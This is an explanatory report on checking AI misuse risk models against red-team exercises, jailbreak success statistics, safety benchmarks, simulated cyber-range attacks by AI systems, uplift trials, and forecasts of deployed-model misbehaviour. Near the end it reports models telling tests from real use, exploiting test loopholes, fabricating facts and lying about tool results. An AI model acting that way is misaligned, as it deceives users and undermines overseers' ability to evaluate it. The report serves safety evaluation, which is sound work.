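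Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a study by Huang and colleagues. The study reported that a new method of getting past a language model's safeguards succeeded on 89% of goals, compared with 31% for an established method. The new method had 392 tries at each goal, from which a program picked the most promising response, while the established method had one scored response per goal. If a single try has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries have a 98% chance of at least one success.

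They also sent each unmodified request 50 times to Llama 2, an older open model. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had compared 17 specialised methods, using about as many tries and a slightly different judge. The best reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Much of the success credited to better methods may have come from trying many times.

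If every attempt at a goal has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then:

share of goals reached after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If every attempt to misuse an AI system has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries each goal 100 times will achieve about 63% of them (1 − 0.99^100). But the success rate is also 1% if attempts always succeed on one goal in a hundred and never on the others. In that case, trying each goal 100 times still achieves only 1% of them. A red team that tries each goal once cannot tell these two systems apart, although a persistent criminal would achieve far more goals with the first.

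Real systems can fall between these extremes. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings of Llama 2, the average success rate per try stayed near 20% under most of them. The share of goals reached within 49 tries changed much more, because some settings gave a small chance of success to goals that had almost none before.

A risk modeller therefore needs to know which rate an estimate corresponds to. SaferAI asked its experts for one probability covering all the repetitions within a stage, so the right comparison is the share of goals reached after a realistic number of tries. Other models multiply the chance of success per attempt by the number of attempts. Using the 63% as the chance per attempt in such a model would overstate the expected number of successes by a factor of 63. Red teams can prevent this by logging every attempt separately. Chouldechova and colleagues point out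 that without detailed logs, a comparison often can't be repaired afterwards.

### Errors by the judge

Red teams often produce too many responses for people to read, so a language model usually decides which attempts succeeded. The effect of its mistakes depends on its sensitivity, the share of real successes that it recognises, and its specificity, the share of failures that it correctly labels as failures:

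reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If a judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and a system fails once in a thousand attempts, the reported failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999, or about 1.1%, which is 11 times the true rate. Out of 10,000 attempts, the judge reports about 109 failures, of which only nine are real.

The same errors also make changes in the true rate look smaller. If the true rate rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the reported rate rises only from 1.1% to 1.9%. A risk model that correctly predicted the tenfold rise would appear to have greatly overestimated it.

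In principle, a modeller can solve the equation for the true rate, but for rare failures this requires knowing the specificity very precisely. If the specificity were 99.1%, the judge would report a rate of 0.99%, and a correction that assumed 99% would give a true rate slightly below zero. Having people reread the 109 reported successes would work better, because it would remove most of the false ones, although it would not recover the one real success that the judge missed.

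For more common failures, the greater danger is that the judge makes different mistakes with different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But the reported rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss failures by one system and count acceptable responses by the other as failures. Even if the red team uses the same judge throughout, it has to check the judge's error rates separately for each system to make the comparison fair.

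### Five benchmarks with exchanged scorers

A benchmark of harmful requests is similar to a red-team exercise but cheaper and easier to repeat. It consists of a set of prompts and a scorer, which is a judge with its instructions and its threshold for calling a response unsafe. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much each part contributes to the result.

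The researchers took five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from major AI companies' usage policies, and paired each one with each of the five scorers. They ran the 25 combinations on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer, so random variation in the answers could not explain differences between scorers.

For the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the average share of answers judged unsafe depended heavily on the scorer:

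| Scorer | Answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions (its own) | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer requires specific harmful details. A risk modeller who predicted 30% could use this table to claim either that the prediction was close or that it was off by a factor of three.

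Across the whole study, swapping the scorer changed a model's unsafe rate more than swapping the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts. But the scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive.

Rankings were more consistent than levels, at least at the extremes. The safest model stayed in the top three for safety in every combination compared, and two models altered to remove their refusals stayed among the four least safe. In the middle, one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. The benchmarks agreed least in this middle range, where a regulator would face close decisions and need a benchmark more than it would to identify a model without refusals.

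The benchmarks' rankings also differed much more for some harms than for others. If two benchmarks measure the same thing when they test privacy, their privacy rankings should correlate more strongly with each other than with their own rankings for other harms, such as fraud or hate speech. But the average correlation between different benchmarks' privacy rankings was only 0.29, while the correlation between privacy and other harms within the same benchmark was 0.69. For fraud and deception, the corresponding figures were 0.84 and 0.81. Only four of the ten harm categories passed this test, all narrowly.

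The 13 models are well behind the leading systems of 2026, so the effects may be larger or smaller in those systems. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also correlated benchmarks with one another, not with red-team exercises. The high correlation for fraud makes it more plausible that the benchmarks measure a common property, but it is not evidence that this property predicts how much a fraudster could achieve.

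### From a score to a risk

A benchmark designer represents a harm with a set of scenarios, collects a language model's written answers to them, and turns the answers into a score. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found weaknesses at each step of this chain of proxies. Of the 210, 81% cover only risks that the designers had defined in advance, 68% rely on single exchanges instead of conversations, and 79% reduce the answers mainly or entirely to a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users.

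They also propose a way to bring a score closer to the units of a risk model. It multiplies the share of harmful requests that a system fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hate and toxicity requests. In a public collection of conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real queries, and hate and toxicity requests made up 0.14%. Multiplying these shares by the rates at which the model did not refuse gives estimated frequencies of about one and seven per 100,000 queries. The estimated risk is therefore about six times as high for hate and toxicity, although the refusal rates differ by only 2.7 percentage points.

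A risk modeller could compare these figures, unlike a refusal rate alone, with an estimate of misbehaviour per million conversations. But the conversion assumes that real requests are about as hard to refuse as the benchmark's. If they are milder or more ambiguous, the result will be wrong even if the refusal rate is exact.

Developers have better material for comparing risk estimates with red-team results, but much of it is internal. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said they based their own decisions on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is, but where it is true, outsiders checking a risk model have to use published benchmarks that developers don't rely on themselves.

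### Simulated networks as a criterion

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a more realistic test. AISI describes its cyber ranges as simulated computer networks, built by experts, in which an AI system has to carry out a complete attack on its own. The result is a probability that the whole chain of steps succeeds, which is much closer to the middle term of the risk equation than a refusal rate is.

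One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first system to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system.

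On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs.

| Cyber range | AI system | Complete attacks |
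|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Step-by-step results can test a risk model's structure as well as its overall estimate. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. A simple risk model might give every step the same independent chance of success and end the attack at the first failure. For three in ten attacks to be completed, each step would need a 96% chance of success, and the average run would complete 18 steps. With only ten runs, the difference between 18 and 22 could easily be luck, but a hundred runs could show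 whether the assumption of independent steps was wrong.

The table also shows how quickly a range stops distinguishing between systems. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but never solved Zero Energy. The two newer systems solved Zero Energy every time, so they can no longer be ranked by success rate, but they still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the first tests that "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

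Different red teams can also reach different conclusions about the same system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the system could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, yet GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardened network in every finished run. Both findings can be correct, because "hardened" can mean different levels of defence. A risk model that gave GPT-6 Astra a high chance of successfully attacking well-defended companies would be consistent with AISI's result but not with Irregular's.

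AISI's test also differs from a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the limits that AISI reported. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and the AI systems' safeguards were off. A configuration error also gave the systems a better starting position than AISI had intended. These conditions probably made the task easier than attacking a real company, but AISI noted that a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the systems would help a human attacker, so the success rates are not estimates of uplift.

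### What active defenders would change

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team and no response to incidents. The earlier ranges had even less protection, and an AI system was not penalized there for setting off alarms. After the Mythos Preview test, AISI wrote that it therefore could not say for sure whether the system could attack well-defended networks.

Defenders matter most when an attacker needs several tries. Suppose each attempt at a stage has a 10% chance of success. Without defenders, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get through, so a test on a range without defenders would show a success rate close to 100%. Now suppose defenders notice 30% of failed attempts and throw the attacker out for good. On each try, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.1 and is thrown out with probability 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. The chance of ever getting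 through is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.27), or 27%.

The people on duty can matter a lot in tests of real organisations. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes how human testers from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, attacked two organisations. The security team at the first stopped the initial intrusion, while the team at the second received alerts but largely let the attack continue. CISA then resumed the test at the first organisation as if an attacker had already got in, and eventually gained full control of the central network at both.

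A report on these exercises could give a success rate of one in two for the first intrusion, or two in two for the later stages. A risk model needs both figures, each matched to the right stage. Comparing only the final result with the model's estimate for a complete attack would hide that one organisation had stopped the attack at the start.

Some researchers now use AI systems as defenders too. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, which proposes test networks defended by language models, reports that these defenders significantly reduced attackers' success rates. Such ranges can test whether an attacker can cope with active defenders, and they are cheaper to repeat than exercises with a human security team. But their results depend on how well the simulated defenders resemble a real company's staff, who may be asleep, or may ignore an alert as the second organisation did.

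SaferAI's models also assume that defenders don't adapt to AI-assisted attacks. If their estimates matched results from a range without a security team, that might be partly because both leave out how defenders respond.

### Using one result twice

A test result cannot validate a risk model that already uses it as an input, which is easy to overlook when the model has many inputs. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright violations by an AI system might cost a medium-sized platform. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate from HarmBench, a benchmark, by the share of queries that try to provoke such a failure (1%), the chance that a violation leads to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year, and typical damages of about $31,600. The result is roughly $10,000 a year. Running HarmBench again could confirm that the failure rate is repeatable, but checking the total would require records of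 actual claims.

Experts who already know the red-team results can make the comparison circular, even if no calculation uses those results. An expert who has read that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs will probably give higher estimates for that system, so comparing those estimates with the Zero Energy results would prove little. SaferAI uses Cybench and BountyBench as indicators, which raises a similar problem for any red-team exercise that reuses tasks from those benchmarks.

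Modellers and testers may also share a scenario without sharing any numbers. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes ranges inspired by the needs of AI risk modelling. This is a sensible way to make a test relevant, and an AI system can still fail a test that modellers expected it to pass. But if the modellers overlooked a route to harm, a range based on their scenarios will probably lack it too.

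A modeller can reduce these problems by finalising the estimates before the red team reports and by keeping some results out of the model. With results for eight systems, for example, the modeller might use five to set the parameters and three to test them, although three is a very small number of results for a test.

### Too few systems to compare

Even when the red-team rates are independent and properly obtained, eight AI systems may be too few to show how well a risk model ranks systems. If the correlation between the rates and the model's estimates is 0.7, the usual approximate 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.94, so the model might rank systems almost perfectly or no better than chance. With 30 systems and the same correlation, the interval would be 0.45 to 0.85.

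Few evaluators can run an expensive exercise on 30 systems, and many of those systems would be versions of one another. Counting each stage of an attack separately would give more data points, but the stages share the same AI system, testers and network, so ten stages of one attack provide much less information than ten separate exercises. Even with many runs, having few test scenarios can limit the evidence. The Decoder reports that AISI treats results from its ranges as weaker evidence than results from narrower tasks, because the ranges cover fewer scenarios.

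A high correlation can also simply reflect the systems' general capability. Ren and colleagues, whom Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite, found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. Newer AI systems tend to be better at most things, including hacking, so any risk model that gives them higher estimates will correlate with red-team results. A risk model has to predict those results better than a ranking by release date before we can conclude that its details add something. No risk model could have done so in the Zero Energy tests, because release date alone puts the three systems in the right order.

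## Randomised trials as a test of predicted uplift

An uplift trial measures how much an AI system helps people complete a task. A red-team exercise can measure what an attacker achieves with the system, but not how much of that the attacker could have achieved without it. In an uplift trial, researchers recruit volunteers, give a randomly chosen half of them the system, set everyone the same task and compare the two groups' success rates. Because the groups are chosen at random, they should be about equally skilled and motivated, so a difference too large to be luck probably comes from the system.

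Early research on biological weapons shows why a comparison group without AI matters. In 2023, Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise and concluded that chatbots would make dangerous pathogens "widely accessible", but they had no such group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a similar exercise that RAND then ran with 45 people, some with the internet alone and some with an AI system as well. The plans from the groups with AI did not score significantly higher.

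### Testing one parameter at a time

An uplift trial suits the partial validation that Jackson and colleagues propose because it can test one parameter of a risk model while the others remain unchecked. In the payment-network example, researchers could start volunteers at the third step, with and without the AI system. If 10% succeed without it and 30% with it, as the model predicts, the prediction has passed a test it could have failed, even though nobody has attacked a real network. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the predicted uplift should be $2 million a year rather than $40 million, even if every other number in the model is right.

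SaferAI's cyber models already produce figures that a trial could check. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* defines one of them, "efficacy uplift", as the probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the probability that it succeeds without AI. In the companion methodology paper, Murray and colleagues write that uplift trials may be "the least noisy form of ground truth" they can predict in advance. Their main alternative is data on real attacks, but AI systems and attacks are changing at the same time. If ransomware attacks doubled in the year after a new system appeared, it would be hard to tell whether that system was the cause. A trial makes the cause easier to identify because the researchers decide who has which system.

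SaferAI hopes to register predictions of cyber trial results before the trials begin, but warns that deriving these predictions from a risk model is not always straightforward. For example, its ransomware estimates are for moderately skilled criminals, so a trial with complete beginners would not test them directly.

### Large gains on paper, small ones in the laboratory

Volunteers have gained most from AI on biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices answered questions or completed coding tasks, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a laboratory procedure.

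That 4.7 is a ratio of odds, so a modeller should not multiply a probability by it. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible plan, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 34% of the AI group did, which is 3.4 times the internet group's rate. If 50% of the internet group did, the AI group's rate would be about 82%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

A trial of practical laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had eight weeks and an equipped laboratory, but almost no instructions. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other could use both the internet and the leading systems from Anthropic, Google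 DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. Five of the 76 people in the internet group did so (6.6%), and four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%).

The AI group did better on less demanding measures. It had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

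A risk model that applied the fourfold gain from computer tasks to laboratory work would therefore give an estimate well outside that range. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice when an AI system is wrong, and that people may learn manual skills better by watching someone else. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system. During the trial, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping, while the internet group became more confident that it would have helped them.

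### A trial of novice hackers

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable cyber trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave half of the 157 participants access to leading AI systems and asked everyone to attempt three complete attack chains. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI, and the differences between the groups were generally not statistically significant.

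On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical skills. A modeller needs the completion rates with and without AI as well as the difference between them, because a rise from 2% to 20% would multiply the expected number of successful attacks by ten, while a rise from 60% to 78% would multiply it by only 1.3.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to carry on, rather than making them better at every step. In SaferAI's models, part of that effect would count towards the number of attackers, because people who would otherwise have given up might now try. A trial can't measure that number, since the researchers decide how many people take part.

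### Forecasts recorded before the result

The biology trial is the clearest case of researchers collecting forecasts of uplift before the result was known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, for the Forecasting Research Institute) reports a survey of 77 people: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Each predicted what share of each trial group would complete the three core tasks. The table compares the result with their median forecasts and with the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

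| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast for the internet group was reasonable. If each person had a 12% chance of success, there would be a 9% chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people. The forecast for the AI group was badly wrong. If each person had a 27% chance of success, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million.

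Superforecasters came closest to the observed success rates, and virologists were furthest away. But a risk model that multiplies its factors uses the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it, and the virologists were closer than the superforecasters on that ratio. The virologists' median forecasts imply a ratio of 1.3 and the superforecasters' imply 2, while the observed ratio was 0.8 and the pooled estimate was 1.4. Both rankings are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists and the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

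Experts also seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, while overestimating how much that improvement would help a novice in a laboratory. In the institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, they expected AI to take years to reach a capability threshold that tests suggested it had already met. Parry and colleagues note more generally that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. In a risk model that infers uplift from predicted benchmark scores, underestimating the scores and overestimating their effect on novices would partly cancel, so the overall estimate could be roughly correct despite both errors.

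### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants depends mostly on how common success is and how large a change the researchers want to detect. Suppose p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real), the standard approximation is:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

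Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% requires 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. The total of 860 is more than five times the size of either the biology or the cyber trial. A rise from 10% to 30%, as in the payment-network example, requires about 60 per group. Trials are therefore least able to detect uplift where success is rare, even though a rise from 5% to 10% would double the expected harm, as would a rise from 40% to 80%.

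A stricter significance level requires a larger trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a level of 0.5% for new causal claims. At that level, a trial would need about 730 people per group to detect the rise from 5% to 10%.

Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group because they expected much higher success rates. At the rate they saw in the internet group, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A larger pilot study would have helped. Consulting more experts would not have been enough, since most of the experts surveyed also overestimated the success rate.

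The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a member of its team in an essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The essay describes finding capable staff as a bigger obstacle than money.

Researchers can learn more from the same number of participants by measuring partial progress, which is more common than complete success, as with the 22 steps in the biology trial. But a modeller then has to estimate how much completing early steps raises the chance of finishing, and too few participants may finish to support that estimate.

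### Volunteers are not attackers

Most participants in the biology trial were undergraduates from the Boston area. The researchers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and told them not to do any homework. A real attacker might be more determined, take longer than eight weeks or get help from a friend. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says it is probably impossible to recruit a truly representative group for this kind of study.

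These differences bias the result in different directions. The trial gave participants a working laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain, so its success rates may be too high. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the AI systems, and someone who learned to use them better might gain more. The METR essay says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

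The two main trials also differed in their treatment of safeguards. The AI systems in the biology trial had no safety classifiers, so the result shows what novices can do with little interference. In the cyber trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. That result is more relevant to the risk from systems with safeguards on. Testing what would happen if criminals obtained an unrestricted system would require a different trial.

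Each trial also covers only some of the steps needed to cause harm. Participants in the biology trial worked on separate tasks and did not have to combine them into one project or use the result to hurt anyone. The rate of success at all three tasks is therefore not the probability of a successful attack.

Estimating the probabilities of several stages from one trial can also produce misleading results, because only the people who pass one stage go on to the next. Suppose half of each group is talented, and only the talented pass stage one without AI, while everyone passes it with AI. AI does not help at stage two, where the talented succeed 40% of the time and the others always fail. The success rate at stage two is then 40% without AI and 20% with it. AI appears to make people worse at stage two, although it has no effect there, because it has let weaker people reach that stage.

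The biology trial had this difficulty because participants needed to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Hong and colleagues warn that they can't cleanly separate AI's effect on individual tasks from design effects like this one. To test a stage properly, researchers would have to start every participant at that stage, as in the payment-network example.

### AI systems change before the results appear

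OpenAI released a new system about two weeks before the biology trial ended, and Anthropic released one four days before it ended. The researchers gave the AI group access to both. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists such updates as a threat to a trial's validity and recommends fixing the version in advance. Fixing the version would make the result easier to interpret, but participants would finish the trial on an older system. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session.

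The cyber trial became outdated even faster. RAND published its results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) described giving the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands by itself, using systems available in April. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. People in the trial had eight hours for the challenges and almost never solved the harder ones.

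Sperisen and colleagues used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a program got stuck. Anyone able to install Claude Code could probably have done the same, but no volunteers took part, so this was not a second uplift trial. A modeller who had used the earlier trial's result for the systems of spring 2026 would have greatly underestimated what novices could do on these challenges. The challenges had no active defenders, so the new result does not show that novices could break into well-defended companies.

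The METR essay proposes running a large trial about twice a year. Developers would keep using benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do. The plan assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected. It would not work for open-weight systems, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

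### What a null result should change

The biology trial is strong evidence against large uplift from the systems of mid-2025, including the jump from 12% to 27% that forecasters expected. It is much weaker evidence against a modest gain. Suppose a modeller had assigned a 50% probability to AI having no effect and 50% to it doubling the odds of completing the three tasks. A trial like this would give a non-significant result about 95% of the time if AI had no effect, and 64% of the time if it doubled the odds. The null result should therefore reduce the modeller's probability for a doubling from 50% to about 40%.

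If the alternative were a tripling of the odds, the probability should fall from 50% to about 22%. These calculations use only the lack of a significant result. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence against uplift, since the AI group had fewer successes, but that group's better progress on individual steps is evidence for uplift. The modeller should not set uplift to zero in any version of the calculation.

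The change should also apply only to the parts of a risk model that depend on the tested skill. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision makes sense because the question also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by people who already have the skills.

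The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. Their median estimate for an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, although AI had multiplied the success rate by five. One way to get 0.7% is to assume that a third of the original risk depends on novices' laboratory skills. That third would grow from 0.1% to 0.5%, while the other 0.2% would stay the same. A risk model that multiplied the whole 0.3% by five would give 1.5%.

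The success rate of the internet group may remain useful longer than the estimate of uplift. According to the METR essay, experts had disagreed about how much novices can do without AI, and the trial gave them a measured baseline. Modellers can use that baseline to interpret later trials, even of new AI systems. The baseline is still uncertain because it is based on five successes among 76 people. Repeating the measurement may also get harder as AI becomes part of ordinary internet use. Active Site had to block AI summaries in search engines, and four people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally.

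## Forecasting misbehaviour before release and checking it afterwards

An uplift trial takes months, and the AI system may be out of date by the time the results appear. Researchers can check much sooner how often a system misbehaves, because its developer can collect enough logs within a few weeks of release. A developer directly tests predictive validity when it records an expected rate of misbehaviour before release and compares it with the actual rate afterwards.

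Ordinary safety tests give little idea of that rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), prepared with the help of more than 100 experts, warns that reliable testing before release has become harder. AI systems now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Test prompts also tend to be harder than ordinary users' prompts.

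OpenAI has tried to narrow this gap by using real conversations as the test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing yet to a direct test of predictive validity for an AI system.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The main trial of the method concerned GPT-5.4 Thinking, which replaced GPT-5.2 Thinking in March 2026. The method has five steps:

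1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers fix the instructions for the graders and count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. Those rates are the forecasts.
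5. After release, the same graders assess the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

The simulation replaces only one reply in each conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model over several turns. Williams and colleagues simulated more turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded both the simulated and the real replies, so the study tests how well the team predicted that model's counts, including its mistakes.

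The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from the coding agent Codex and from other companies' software, so the rates may not hold for those uses.

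The results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are back-tests. Only GPT-5.4 had forecasts that the team registered before looking at the outcome.

### What the team registered, and when

The team publicly registered its forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The outcomes came from conversations between 12 and 26 March, but according to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at them until 21 April. The team therefore made the April forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

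After seeing the outcomes, the team found errors in both baselines it was comparing with the simulation. It had miscalculated the estimates for the baseline that used hard test prompts. The other baseline used GPT-5.2's rates unchanged, and the team had copied one of them as 74 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both errors had made the simulation look better than it was.

The table shows the p-value for each comparison at each stage. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the simulation if the simulation had no real advantage.

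| Forecasts | Compared with "no change" | Compared with hard test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered on 20 April, blind to outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts with corrected baselines | 0.6567 | 0.0469 |

The forecasts made before release passed neither test at the usual 5% level. The final, corrected forecasts passed the test against hard prompts, but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

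At release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also gave expected rates for the 11 kinds of disallowed content. Ten of the 11 real rates in the later study were higher than forecast, although OpenAI had expected them to be lower because other safeguards would stop some of the bad replies. For sexual content, the forecast was 47 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 110. OpenAI may have changed how it measured these rates between the two documents, so forecasting error may not explain all of the difference.

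### Does the simulation beat assuming that nothing changes?

The first hypothesis was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour better than a "no change" baseline, which assumes each misbehaviour will be as common with the new model as with the old one. A forecasting method that can't beat this baseline adds little to what the developer already knows.

The team scored each forecast with a standard rule that gives a lower score to a forecast that makes the observed count less surprising:

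score = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and q is the observed rate. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the result (p-value = 0.6567) does not support the hypothesis.

A few common behaviours largely decided this average. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate (the "no change" forecast) | GPT-5.4, simulation forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
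|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

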